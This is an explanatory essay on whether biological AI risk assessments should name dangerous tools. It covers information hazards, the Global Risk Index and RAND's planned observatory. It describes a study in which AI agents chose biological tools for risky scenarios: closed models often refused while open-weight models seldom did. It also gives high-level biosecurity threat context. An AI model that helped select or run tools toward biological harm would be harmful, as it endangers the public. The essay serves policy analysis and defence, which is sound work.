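# Naming dangerous biological AI systems or describing them by category: disclosure norms in public risk assessments

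## Biological AI tools and the decision to publish their names

Biological AI tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein and genome sequences. They predict the shape of a protein, estimate the effects of a mutation, or propose molecules that do not exist in nature. Laboratories use them to develop vaccines and drugs. Some could also help a person make a biological weapon, and researchers, companies and governments now assess how dangerous particular AI systems could be. Anyone who publishes such an assessment must choose between system-level reporting, which names the system each finding concerns, and category-level reporting, which gives findings about a class of systems, usually as counts or averages, without naming them.

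In a hypothetical case, an assessor studies twenty protein-design tools and gives three of them the highest danger rating. One of the three, Tool A, comes from a university laboratory, and anyone can download it. Based on the same work, the assessor could truthfully write either "Tool A received the highest danger rating, and it is free to download" or "Of twenty protein-design tools, three received the highest danger rating, and at least one of the three is free to download."

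With the named version, a scientist who uses Tool A can look it up, repeat the assessment, and object if the rating is wrong. The same scientist learns from the category version only that the field has a problem. The difference is smaller for a regulator. Knowing that the figure is three in twenty may be enough to argue for a rule on protein-design tools in general, but a regulator who wants to ask a laboratory about its plans won't know which one to contact. Tool A's developers learn from the named version that they have something to fix, at the same time as everyone else. They may learn nothing from the category version, because they can easily assume that the three are other people's tools, and the makers of the seventeen lower-rated tools come under undeserved suspicion. The named version gives a person who means harm a place to start, while the category version leaves that person with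 twenty candidates and a reason to think a search might succeed.

Assessors who leave names out are thinking of that last reader. The Global Risk Index, for example, describes tools by category. It is a survey by the research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and was the forerunner of RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

### What the tools take in and put out

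A general-purpose model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini takes requests in ordinary language on almost any subject. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that performs a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. A biological AI tool usually takes in biological data and produces more of it. AlphaFold, probably the best known, predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence, a string of letters that stand for the protein's building blocks. Design tools work in reverse. The user specifies a shape or function, and the tool proposes a protein to match.

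*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews what biological AI tools have achieved. One model, ESM3, produced a working version of green fluorescent protein, which biologists use as a glowing marker. The new protein's sequence matched the closest known fluorescent protein at only 58% of positions. Another model, ProGen, produced lysozymes, which are enzymes that break down bacterial cell walls. These worked about as well as natural lysozymes, with as little as 31% of the sequence in common. None of these proteins evolved naturally, and nobody had to find them by trial and error.

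Some biological tools have much the same internal design as a chatbot but are trained on different material, so they learn "patterns of life rather than patterns of language", in the words of a Georgetown University explainer. For this reason, Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, classed a language model trained on genetic sequences as a biological design tool. His paper made an early and clear distinction between chatbots and biological tools, and his definition covers tools that help design proteins or other biological agents. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, uses a broader definition that includes platforms that automate laboratory experiments. The literature also uses several labels (BT, BDT, BAIM) for overlapping sets of systems, and the number of tools in a category depends on the assessor's definition.

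Sandbrink expected general-purpose models to bring existing knowledge within reach of more people, and biological design tools to let already capable groups do things that nobody can do today. Experts still differ on which of these risks they emphasise. At a roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on, some participants stressed the wider access that language models give, while others stressed the capabilities beyond today's that specialised tools might bring.

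The split exists partly because the tools are hard to use. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), a user has to choose the right tool, work from a command line, prepare the inputs, write scripts and interpret technical outputs. Halstead thought scientific novices were unlikely to manage this. AI agents, general-purpose models that can plan and operate other software, are making the tools easier to use. The Forum cites tests in which agents carried out the first steps of selecting and running several biological tools. General-purpose models have also begun to do the design work themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs. The Belfer Center at Harvard accordingly lists open-source biological tools alongside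 language models as lowering barriers in the near term, which one would not have expected from Sandbrink's scheme.

### Who builds them, and what open release changes

A handful of technology companies make the leading general-purpose models, but biological tools are cheaper to develop, and their makers include university groups, research institutes and companies of every size. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The analysts examined 57 of the most advanced tools and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. They found no correlation between how relevant a tool's abilities were to misuse and how accessible it was.

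Halstead traces this openness to the norms of biomedical science, where researchers expect to share what they make. Sharing has large benefits. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on safeguards, says in the Axios article *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that biological data is open because biology exists "for discovery and saving lives". But she worries more about open tools and data, including those from academia, than about the proprietary ones that drug companies already restrict.

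Open release matters to disclosure because it determines what people can do once they know a tool's name. If Tool A runs only on its developer's servers, a published warning may attract people who want to misuse the tool, but the developer can restrict accounts or add a check the same week, so that the tool no longer does the dangerous thing. If the developer has instead released open weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, anyone can run or alter a copy, and the developer cannot recall those copies. Halstead notes that users can generally remove the safeguards from an open model easily and cheaply. The name stays useful to an attacker for as long as copies circulate. Telling the developer in private achieves much less than it would for a hosted service, though it may still lead the developer to withhold the next version or stop distributing the current one.

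### Information hazards and attention hazards

Biologists describe work as dual-use when the same knowledge or technique can serve good and harmful ends. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) relays a Google DeepMind researcher's example that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". A misuse-relevant capability is something a tool can do that would help a person cause biological harm, but having one does not make the tool a weapon. Chan and colleagues distinguish between predicting a protein's structure, designing a working protein, writing a genome-length sequence, building a living organism and building a dangerous one, and they warn against treating every generative output as equally worrying. Halstead judges that most biological tools present limited risks.

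The vocabulary for thinking about publication comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper classifies these hazards by what is communicated. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be enough for a capable reader to work out the details; before 1945, for example, just knowing that a fission bomb was possible would have been very valuable. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to material that is already "known".

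Bostrom argues that an adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, so anyone who points out the most potent few has done part of that search. He adds that the conclusions of people who work on defence may be more useful to an adversary the better they focus on the greatest vulnerabilities.

An attention hazard is an information hazard in which the dangerous fact is already available and the risk comes from drawing attention to it. If the assessor of Tool A ran experiments and discovered an ability that nobody had reported, the risk in publishing the result would come from the new fact itself. If the assessor instead found the ability on the ninth page of the laboratory's own paper and moved Tool A to the top of a ranking, readers would learn nothing they could not have looked up, but the ranking would save a hostile reader from going through the papers on the other nineteen tools.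 The ranking adds a name-hazard link, the statement that this named system has this dangerous property. This link can be sensitive even when the property is public and the name already appears in a database such as the one kept by the research institute Epoch AI, which lists many biological models.

Halstead proposes that governments regularly review the published literature on biological tools. He argues that this would not substantially increase risk, because it would uncover nothing new. But he says governments should not share the results publicly, since a review could still draw attention to dangerous information.

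Bostrom's typology does not settle whether Halstead is right. Bostrom catalogued the ways in which knowledge can harm, but he expressly left aside how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. He also considered only true information, so if Tool A's rating is mistaken, the damage to its developers falls outside the typology, although an assessor would have to count it. He warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An assessment that announces three dangerous tools but declines to name them runs some of the same risk.

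### Naming, releasing and publishing a method

The openness of a biological AI tool involves at least three choices, which different people may make, though people often argue about it as if it were a single choice.

The developer decides whether to release a biological AI tool, usually before any outside assessor has looked at it. Naming the tool in a risk assessment, or leaving its name out, does not change who can use it. A developer can also publicly name a system while restricting access to its capabilities. Axios reported that Anthropic named Claude when it announced its protein-design result, but kept protein design and other research-biology capabilities out of general access in its most capable model.

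An assessor may also hold a description of the method, meaning how the tests worked or, more dangerously, how someone could use the tool to cause harm. Halstead names AlphaFold 2 as an ordinary example of the field but gives no specific account of how anyone could misuse a biological tool, which he says he left out because of concerns about spreading such knowledge. The objection to publishing a method is that readers could learn from it, while a name alone teaches no biology but lets readers know which tool to look for. An argument for withholding one is therefore not enough to justify withholding the other. An assessor could name Tool A and give its rating without the reasons. That would keep the method private, but the scientist would lose much of what they wanted from the named version because nobody could check the rating.

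### How large the risk is now

Experts disagree about how much these tools add to the risk of a biological attack. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026), a RAND report published in December, describes the risks as significant and finds no existing mechanism for tying safeguards to specific advances in capability. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) goes further, stating that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape". *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. That figure covers AI in general, not biological tools specifically, and combines views about the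 present and the near future. Guerra, who wants more safeguards, told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

Some biologists with direct experience of the work dispute the more alarming forecasts. Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally and develops AI for protein design, published a rebuttal in 2026, which Belshaw quotes with approval in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, describes the dismissive view that virus design is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do, and that production demands more expertise than malicious groups can assemble. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering himself, thinks this view is complacent. He argues that the tools already beat experts at certain design tasks and let moderately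 skilled people alter existing viruses, but cannot invent a virus from nothing or replace the supplies that production requires. He cites the design of proteins that bind a target, where about one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did in 2025, so a small team can now make progress at low cost.

The experimental evidence is limited. Chan and colleagues (September 2026) found no published study in which AI had designed a novel human pathogen that researchers then made and validated. They also report a randomised trial with 153 participants in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, and a 2026 study in which novices with such models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. Both studies tested general-purpose models, so they bear on biological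 tools only indirectly, and those models have improved a great deal since. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review by a researcher with some fifteen years in and around biodefence, is mainly about the gap between what such evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

The more dangerous Tool A is, the more useful its name is to both regulators and attackers, so a larger risk is not by itself a reason to withhold the name. The stage at which an attacker gets stuck matters more. If the sceptics are right, the difficulties begin after the design is finished, and knowing the best design tool helps an attacker very little. If Kaelber is right, some people could run a tool and benefit from it but may not know which one to pick, and a published name would help them substantially. A state programme would have less need of the name, because its own specialists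 could read the literature.

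## Reporting by category: the Global Risk Index and what followed it

A category-level report states how many systems in a defined class have a certain property, without giving results for individual systems. For example, readers told only that three of twenty protein-design tools received the highest danger rating cannot tell which three.

Assessors have other ways of keeping a sensitive detail out of print that are easy to mistake for category-level reporting. The examples below show how these would apply to the same twenty tools.

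| Practice | What the public would see | What would stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Category-level reporting | Three of the twenty tools received the highest rating, and at least one of the three is free to download | Every name and every individual result |
| Labels in place of names | "Model 7: university laboratory, free to download, highest rating", then nineteen similar lines | The names |
| One blacked-out field | All twenty names, with developers and release dates, and a blank where each rating would be | The ratings |
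| Invented examples | An imaginary tool that the assessor takes through the scoring method | Everything about the twenty real tools |

When labels replace names, each tool still has its own row. A reader can see that the tool with the highest rating also comes from a university and is free to download, and each extra fact makes its name easier to guess. Reporting only totals separates most of these facts, though "at least one of the three is free to download" still links two of them. Blacking out a field, as Epoch AI does with one field of its database, leaves the names visible and hides the hazard information. A regulator who reads such a list learns which tools exist but not how many are dangerous.

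RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (February 2026) sets out a way to score how much AI could help someone modify a virus. It uses invented examples, so there is no real tool to conceal. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) note in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that the method concentrates on five viral capabilities. Readers can learn from the examples in a report like this how to score a tool, but not how many existing tools would score badly.

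### How the assessors chose and scored the tools

The Global Risk Index reports on real tools by category. Toby Webster, Richard Moulange and four co-authors wrote it, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published it with RAND Europe in September 2025. Its full title is *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools: Summary Assessment & Methods Report*. The public version summarizes the ratings and describes the scoring method in enough detail for others to apply it. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, cites the report.

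Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, goes through the method in slides for a January webinar. Sana Zakaria works at RAND Europe and is one of the index's co-authors. The team first defined eight categories of tool:

- viral vector design (vectors are viruses that researchers alter to carry genes into cells, for example in gene therapy)
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
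- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction
- host–pathogen interaction prediction
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- experimental design, simulation and automation

The last category includes software that plans or runs laboratory work, so the index's definition of a biological tool is broad, closer to Halstead's than to Sandbrink's.

The team then found 1,131 tools from 76 countries: 890 through a literature search, 196 from experts and 45 through a targeted search. Chan and colleagues give a count of 1,107, evidently from the same survey, since the numbers of countries and finalists match. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that the index found "more than 1,100", which fits either number. The difference of 24 doesn't affect the ratings, because the team rated only the 57 finalists.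 Hanke and colleagues cite a separate survey that also covers more than 1,100 models.

Of the 1,131 tools, the team shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities, those at the leading edge of the field. It then narrowed these to 57 finalists, which Zakaria calls a "minimal set". The team wanted the finalists to cover different tasks within each category, different types of tool and different misuse-relevant capabilities. The finalists came from 24 countries, and most had been released in the 18 months before the research.

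The 57 finalists are about 5% of the tools the team found, and the team chose them for variety among the more advanced ones, so the proportion of dangerous tools among them is a poor guide to the proportion in the field. Hanke and colleagues, citing the index, say that most biological AI models developed so far pose no substantial risk. The team left the other 310 shortlisted tools out of the final scoring. Without a list of finalists, a scientist cannot tell whether the team rated a particular tool as harmless or never rated it.

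The team scored each finalist on two things. One was its misuse-relevant capability, on a scale that runs from "very low" to "critical", according to Hanke and colleagues. The capabilities in question depend on the category, so an assessor looks for different things in a protein-design tool and in a tool that predicts a pathogen's properties. The other was maturity and availability, roughly how finished a tool is and how easily someone can get hold of it. A composite score then put each tool into one of three groups:

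- 13 tools (23%) were Red, for which the team recommended action.
- 15 tools (26%) were Amber. RAND says these warrant a case-by-case follow-up assessment.
- 29 tools (51%) needed no immediate action.

A Red rating is a reason to examine a tool more closely. Zakaria presents the scores as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, including interactive and computational work, and recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system do harmful things) for priority tools. Publishing the thirteen names would therefore have attached a provisional warning to each tool before testing could confirm or remove it. But without the names, an independent laboratory with the right skills and equipment would not know which tools to test.

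### Eight tools out of thirteen

The index is also the source of the figure, repeated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that 61.5% of the tools in the Red group are fully open. The group has only 13 tools, so the number of fully open ones must be 8. The decimal place makes the figure look as if it came from a much larger sample. If the assessors had judged one of those eight not to be fully open, the figure would have dropped by almost eight percentage points, to 53.8%.

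Of the 57 finalists, 82.5% have at least one open-source component, which works out to 47 tools. The 61.5% figure for dangerous tools counts only those that are open throughout, whereas a tool with one open component may keep its most important part closed. The two percentages therefore don't show that dangerous tools are less open than the rest.

The Red ratings also do not show that dangerous tools are especially likely to be open. The composite score includes availability, so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than a closed tool with the same abilities. Chan and colleagues report no correlation between accessibility and capability alone, which is the fairer comparison.

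People can already run eight of the Red tools on their own machines, so requiring hosted services to check their users would not affect most of the Red group. A government can see this without knowing the tools' names.

### From omission to norm

In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) drew a general lesson from the missing names. They wrote the paper at a three-day hackathon in April 2026 with Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. They examined whether American and British rules cover AI tools for protein engineering. They chose this category because, they say, the index found more need for immediate action there than in any other.

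The paper notes that the index does not disclose its finalists, "which we interpret as a deliberate infohazard mitigation choice" (infohazard is short for information hazard). The team decided to do the same, arguing that naming highly capable tools in an analysis of gaps in the rules "could function as a roadmap for misuse rather than a resource for policymakers". The abstract describes their category-level approach as "consistent with responsible disclosure norms".

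This is weak evidence of the intent behind the index, because Manlangit and colleagues infer the motive and quote no explanation from the people who made the decision. They call their work a "fast, scrappy proof-of-concept", and they seem not to have known the index well. They refer to four remaining categories after protein engineering, when there are seven, and their names for the four do not match the index's.

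Their reading is still plausible. RAND plans to restrict the detailed assessments in the index's successor to trusted governments, which suggests that someone has considered who should see such information. But if the omission was deliberate, it did not follow from a general rule against naming tools. Lee and colleagues, also writing for RAND, tested whether AI agents could choose and run biological tools. They named the two tools that the agents ran and included a threat model for each, describing how someone might misuse it. Barbara Del Castello co-wrote both that report and the index, and Zakaria peer-reviewed the report. One possible explanation for the difference is that naming two test cases saves an attacker less searching than naming the top thirteen tools from a survey of more than a thousand. Another is that a study of how agents handle particular software is hard to follow or repeat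 if the software isn't named.

"Responsible disclosure" is also an odd term for what the hackathon team did. In software security, where the phrase is common, it usually means that someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Manlangit and colleagues do not describe contacting developers or planning to publish the names later.

The paper says that it refers to tools only by category, but its results section names a family of protein-design tools, and its limitations section names several other well-known models. Both passages discuss how completely Epoch AI's databases cover the field, and the paper gives no danger rating for any of the tools. The team published its code but withheld the data files containing what it calls "sensitive tool-risk correlations".

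In practice, these reports avoided linking named tools to specific hazards. This is easier to defend than a ban on names, since it would be hard to write a paper about protein engineering without mentioning any of the software. But it requires more judgement, because a paper about missing safeguards casts some suspicion on any tool it names, even in a sentence that is only about a database.

Manlangit and colleagues did not have the names of the index's finalists, so they built a substitute list from Epoch AI's data. They started with 361 protein-engineering models and could assign a country to 103 of them, of which 42 were American and 11 British. They acknowledge that their list differs from the index's finalists and omits some of the most influential models. The counts are therefore a weak basis for their claim that the United States needs rules more urgently.

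Their main finding hardly depends on which protein-design tools the index rated Red. They examined 18 laws, policies and guidance documents, 14 American and 4 British, and found none with an enforceable requirement that applies when an AI tool produces a protein design, before anyone makes the physical material. Existing controls begin later, for instance when a customer orders synthetic DNA. Readers can check the finding by reading the documents.

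### A funder that uses the method

The scoring method is also used where names would be of little help. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccine development, and an increasing part of that work involves AI. Its template for identifying the risks of AI tools, dated 2 February 2026, requires applicants to assess any AI tool they want CEPI to fund. For guidance on types of biological tool and their misuse-relevant capabilities, the template refers applicants to the Risk Level rubric, a scoring guide in an appendix to the Global Risk Index that describes what earns each level.

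Applicants then rate their own project on scales from 1 to 4, estimating how much the tool would help a skilled person do harm more quickly or easily than existing methods allow, how far it would lower the barrier for someone without expertise, and how much it does without human direction. They also weigh benefits against risks, and must justify any plan to make the tool fully open source. CEPI's reviewers can accept the project, ask for more information, add oversight or reject the project. CEPI may also require an outside evaluation or managed access, under which the developer controls who can use the tool.

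Most of these tools do not exist yet when the applicant fills in the form, so no list of dangerous tools could include them. According to Hanke and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, the index was intended for this use, and its first recommendation was that developers and funders apply the rubrics before funding or building a tool. They want such reviews to become routine for the small share of biological models that raise serious concerns. They argue that early review suits biological tools because developers build many of them for one purpose and know from the start what the tool should be able to do. It works less well for broad foundation models, whose abilities are harder to foresee.

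They also point out that the index's rubrics were designed for finished tools, and that nobody has yet explored how well they work on plans. The missing names may matter here after all, because an applicant who must decide whether a tool would cause a "moderate" or a "significant" increase in the likelihood of harm has no familiar tool with a known score to compare it with. Two applicants with similar projects could choose differently, and both have a reason to choose the lower score. CEPI's reviewers can correct for this only if they have a standard of their own. An applicant who wants to build on an existing open tool has a more basic problem, because they cannot find out from the index whether that tool is one of the thirteen.

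### The Risk Index Observatory

The index describes the field at one moment, and it was bound to date quickly because most of its finalists were less than 18 months old at the time of the research. To address this, RAND intends to update its Risk Index Observatory continuously. It expects that automated web searches will eventually detect new tools soon after they appear. A specially trained language model would read the technical descriptions and help with a first screening, and experts would then review the tools that seem most important.

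For the observatory, RAND plans a public website with "high-level summaries and visualisations", and more detailed dashboards and assessments for "trusted government audiences". This suggests that the public pages will leave out names, though RAND does not say so outright. A regulator with access to the detailed material could then find out which laboratory to contact. RAND's choice of which governments to trust matters a lot, since the finalists alone came from 24 countries.

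In August 2026 RAND still said the public website "will be available". An entry dated 1 June 2026 on RAND's *terrorism risk management* page describes the observatory in the present tense, but it is a project listing rather than a launch announcement.

Continuous updating would make the public figures more useful but would also make it harder to keep the tools anonymous. The index gave one set of totals for 57 tools. If a continuously updated count of high-risk tools rises by one shortly after a prominent release, readers will suspect the newly released tool, and they may blame the wrong developer. Publishing at fixed intervals and in larger batches would reduce this problem but sacrifice some of the early warning that RAND wants to provide.

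Developers would get a calculator where they could enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and receive a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result would not be a safety certificate. Zakaria also mentions briefings for governments, industry and researchers, but she does not promise that developers will be told when their own tools receive a bad rating, and RAND's project page includes no such promise. Tool A's developers could discover the problem themselves if they used the calculator.

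## The argument for withholding names

Assessors who leave names out have seldom explained why at any length. Manlangit and colleagues did it in a phrase, when they warned that naming tools could give people a roadmap for misuse. A fuller version of the argument has five premises:

1. Some people who mean harm do not know which biological AI tool would serve them.
2. An expert ranking with names would tell them.
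3. Some of them would act on it.
4. Nobody can undo publication, and nobody can recall open weights.
5. An assessment can deliver most of its benefits without public names.

The conclusion is that assessors should keep names out of public reports. Publishing names does this kind of harm only if premises 1 to 3 are all true. Premise 4 means that wrongly publishing a name can't be undone, and premise 5 means that withholding names has few drawbacks. Someone could accept the first four premises and still publish the names if the drawbacks of withholding them were too great.

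### Whether attackers need help finding a tool

A few years ago, a person looking for a biological tool had to read the scientific literature or know someone who did, but now they can ask an AI agent. In a study published in June 2026, Lee and colleagues tested how well agents answer, assuming a user with some background in the life sciences but no experience of specialised tools.

The researchers wrote 61 questions around tools that the Global Risk Index had identified as state of the art. In 32, the agent had to pick software for a function alone, such as generating protein structures. The other 29 described a biological goal that carried some risk. Each question came in two formats: the agent either chose from 53 tools taken from the private version of the index or had to name a tool without a list. Seven agents, four built on closed models and three on open-weight ones, attempted every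 question three times with access to web search.

On the bare-function questions with a list to choose from, six of the seven scored above 80%, and all seven did only slightly worse without the list. Scores fell on the risky scenarios. Most of the closed models often refused these or were stopped by a content filter, while the open-weight models seldom refused. Accuracy was also lower on the scenarios the agents did answer, but these were different questions from the bare-function ones, so they may just have been harder. Lee and colleagues conclude that if choosing a tool is an obstacle at all, current models can help people overcome it.

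This is a serious problem for premise 1. If anyone with an open-weight model can find out which tool does a given job, a published list may save them little time. But the agents had an easier task than an assessor, because they got credit for any suitable tool and didn't have to say which was the most capable, the most finished or the most dangerous. They also started from a specific job, which a person with only a vague wish to do harm might not be able to describe. And a novice may not notice when an agent gives a wrong answer. A published ranking would help with all three problems, and nobody can refuse to show it to a particular reader. How much time it would save is unknown, because the study did not compare people who had such a list with people who had only an agent.

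Another reason to doubt that lists of tools matter much is that people who can build their own have less use for them. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in April 2026, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that agents will help people alter biological tools and build new ones, as well as use existing ones. In their case study, an AI engineer with no experience in biology used a coding agent to reproduce in a weekend a result on an open biological model that had taken an expert several weeks, though the engineer could draw on later publications that the expert had lacked. Building a tool from scratch is also getting cheaper. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which probably cost about $1 million in 2021, could now cost as little as $50,000. Three graduate students took four months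 to make an open model that matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3. The Frontier Model Forum likewise expects that some non-experts may use agents to assemble tools for narrow tasks.

A lack of data may prevent an attacker from building their own version of an existing tool. AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that took decades and about $12 billion to fill. Righetti and colleagues think a shortage of good data may be a strong bottleneck for harmful capabilities too, though they are unsure and expect the answer to vary between biological problems. Where data is the constraint, an attacker could not easily recreate what an existing tool contains, so its name remains useful to them.

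Agents also affect premise 1 in the opposite direction by making the tools easier to run, which makes Tool A's name more useful to a novice than it used to be. But in RAND's tests, the agents were better at choosing tools than at operating them, so a would-be attacker already has the most help with identifying the tool. Premise 1 is probably still true of some people, but fewer than when the Global Risk Index came out in September 2025.

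### What an expert's verdict adds

Someone who can list the candidates may still not know which of them are dangerous. Esvelt (2021), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that this matters for viruses. In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, he told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that malevolent actors will not bother to make a virus unless they are at least somewhat confident that it would cause a pandemic. Nature contains millions of viruses, he argued, and probably only a few hundred could cause a pandemic, so someone who picked one blindly would have poor odds. Those odds improve when respected laboratories test a particular virus and report that it looks dangerous. Esvelt compared this testing to nuclear testing, because both make a threat credible. He urged the government to stop funding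 the virus tests, which he estimated make up well under 1% of virology.

A high rating for Tool A would save a hostile reader some searching. It would also give that reader a reason to spend months on Tool A instead of another tool, because the rating comes from an independent expert, while most developers describe their own tool as powerful.

The comparison with viruses is weaker than it looks. The Global Risk Index team found 1,131 tools, not millions, and a person can try several pieces of software without a laboratory. An identified virus is itself dangerous, whereas a design tool produces proposals that someone must still make and test. The verdict on a tool is also less certain, because a Red rating is provisional. A wrong rating would harm the developer but not the public, since it may send an attacker to a tool that doesn't work.

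Esvelt's argument was aimed at a real programme, DEEP VZN, which the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched in October 2021. It was a five-year, $125 million effort to find unknown viruses in wildlife before they reached people. Critics said it would end with a public list of viruses ranked by danger. In December 2021, two White House biosecurity officials privately advised USAID's head to shut it down. USAID ended the programme in July 2023. When the BMJ Group revealed the decision that September, USAID cited "the relative risks and impact of our programming".

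DEEP VZN might never have produced the ranking. U.S. Right to Know's *Could our nation’s newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?* cites project documents, obtained by the campaign group, in which DEEP VZN's written precautions strictly prohibited ranking viruses by their risk of starting a pandemic. But the critics had a precedent in PREDICT, an earlier USAID programme that had published which of its viruses posed the greatest risk of infecting humans. They could also answer that the prohibition would not stop someone else from making a ranking. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected to publishing the viruses' genetic sequences at all, because others could work from them.

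Defenders thought the knowledge was worth having. Colin Carlson of Georgetown University credited PREDICT with adding to the sequence libraries that let taxonomists classify the COVID-19 virus quickly. Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins University replied that such programmes had no benefits "whatsoever". Other opponents said that monitoring people and livestock would do more good at less risk.

The end of DEEP VZN only modestly supports withholding the names of tools. Much of the opposition concerned accidents, such as a field worker catching a virus from a bat, and reading a paper about protein design carries no such risk. USAID did not say how far fears about published information had influenced its decision. The critics also wanted to prevent the discoveries themselves. Ebright thought that nobody should do the work and that classifying the results would not make it safe. By contrast, once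 an AI tool has been released, an assessor can choose only how much to say about it.

### Whether anyone would act

The best-known evidence that attackers pay attention to what defenders say is a message from a computer that a reporter bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan. The seller claimed that the computer came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*, an article by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reproduces part of the message, which was addressed to Atif and dated 15 April 1999. In it Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, discussed chemical and biological weapons and wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He explained that the enemy had repeatedly voiced concern that people could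 easily make such weapons from readily available materials. The two men started a programme the next month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

Al-Zawahiri was describing an attention hazard from the adversary's side, and the memo supports premise 3, since he and Atif did act. But it is awkward evidence for assessors who publish by category, because the warnings he mentioned were about a whole class of weapons. A report that leaves out the names hides which tools to use but still reveals that such tools exist. Anyone who reads that eight of the thirteen highest-rated tools in the Global Risk Index are fully open learns that something dangerous exists and is easy to get, which is almost exactly what al-Zawahiri took from his enemies' statements. An assessor who thought the memo was decisive would have to withhold the totals as well, and then a government would have no public evidence to base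 a rule on.

Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the warning may have come from William Cohen, then US secretary of defense. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. If he was the source, this would be an example of a name steering a choice, because he named a particular agent and al-Qaeda's programme then worked on it. But the link is a conjecture, supported by a photograph, allegedly found in Afghanistan, of Cohen with the bag. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. If he was right, discretion by defenders would not have prevented that interest.

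Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme failed. Its first microbiologist could not obtain a strain that causes disease, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A successor set up in a laboratory in Kandahar, which al-Qaeda had to abandon after the invasion in October 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and equipment but also acquired only a harmless strain, the kind used in vaccines. Both groups knew which weapon they wanted but had trouble obtaining and producing it. AI may have done little to change that. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper, argues that AI science agents are good at planning and running software but still struggle with hands-on laboratory work, and so do not lower barriers equally for everyone. It argues for focusing concern on actors who can pair agents with automated laboratories, especially well-funded groups outside government.

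Such groups may not need a published list. Al-Zawahiri told Atif that finding a specialist would be "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed, and a specialist in protein design would know the leading tools. A name most helps readers who can do the laboratory work, or have someone to do it for them, but don't know anyone who uses these tools. Estimates of how many people could do that work vary widely. Esvelt told Congress in 2021 that thousands of people could assemble a virus from published information. Pita and Gunaratna stress that even the American and Soviet state programmes, with large teams, ran into serious difficulty, but they were writing about producing and spreading anthrax, a bacterium, so their view does not directly contradict Esvelt's.

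Premise 3 requires only that some people would act, and the al-Qaeda programme shows that some would. Those who favour withholding add that an attack could be so destructive that even a small increase in its likelihood would outweigh considerable inconvenience to scientists. That is reasonable, but the size of the increase still matters, and nobody has measured it. If the severity of the worst outcome were enough to justify withholding names, it would also justify withholding the totals and much of the biology on which the tools were trained.

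### What nobody can take back

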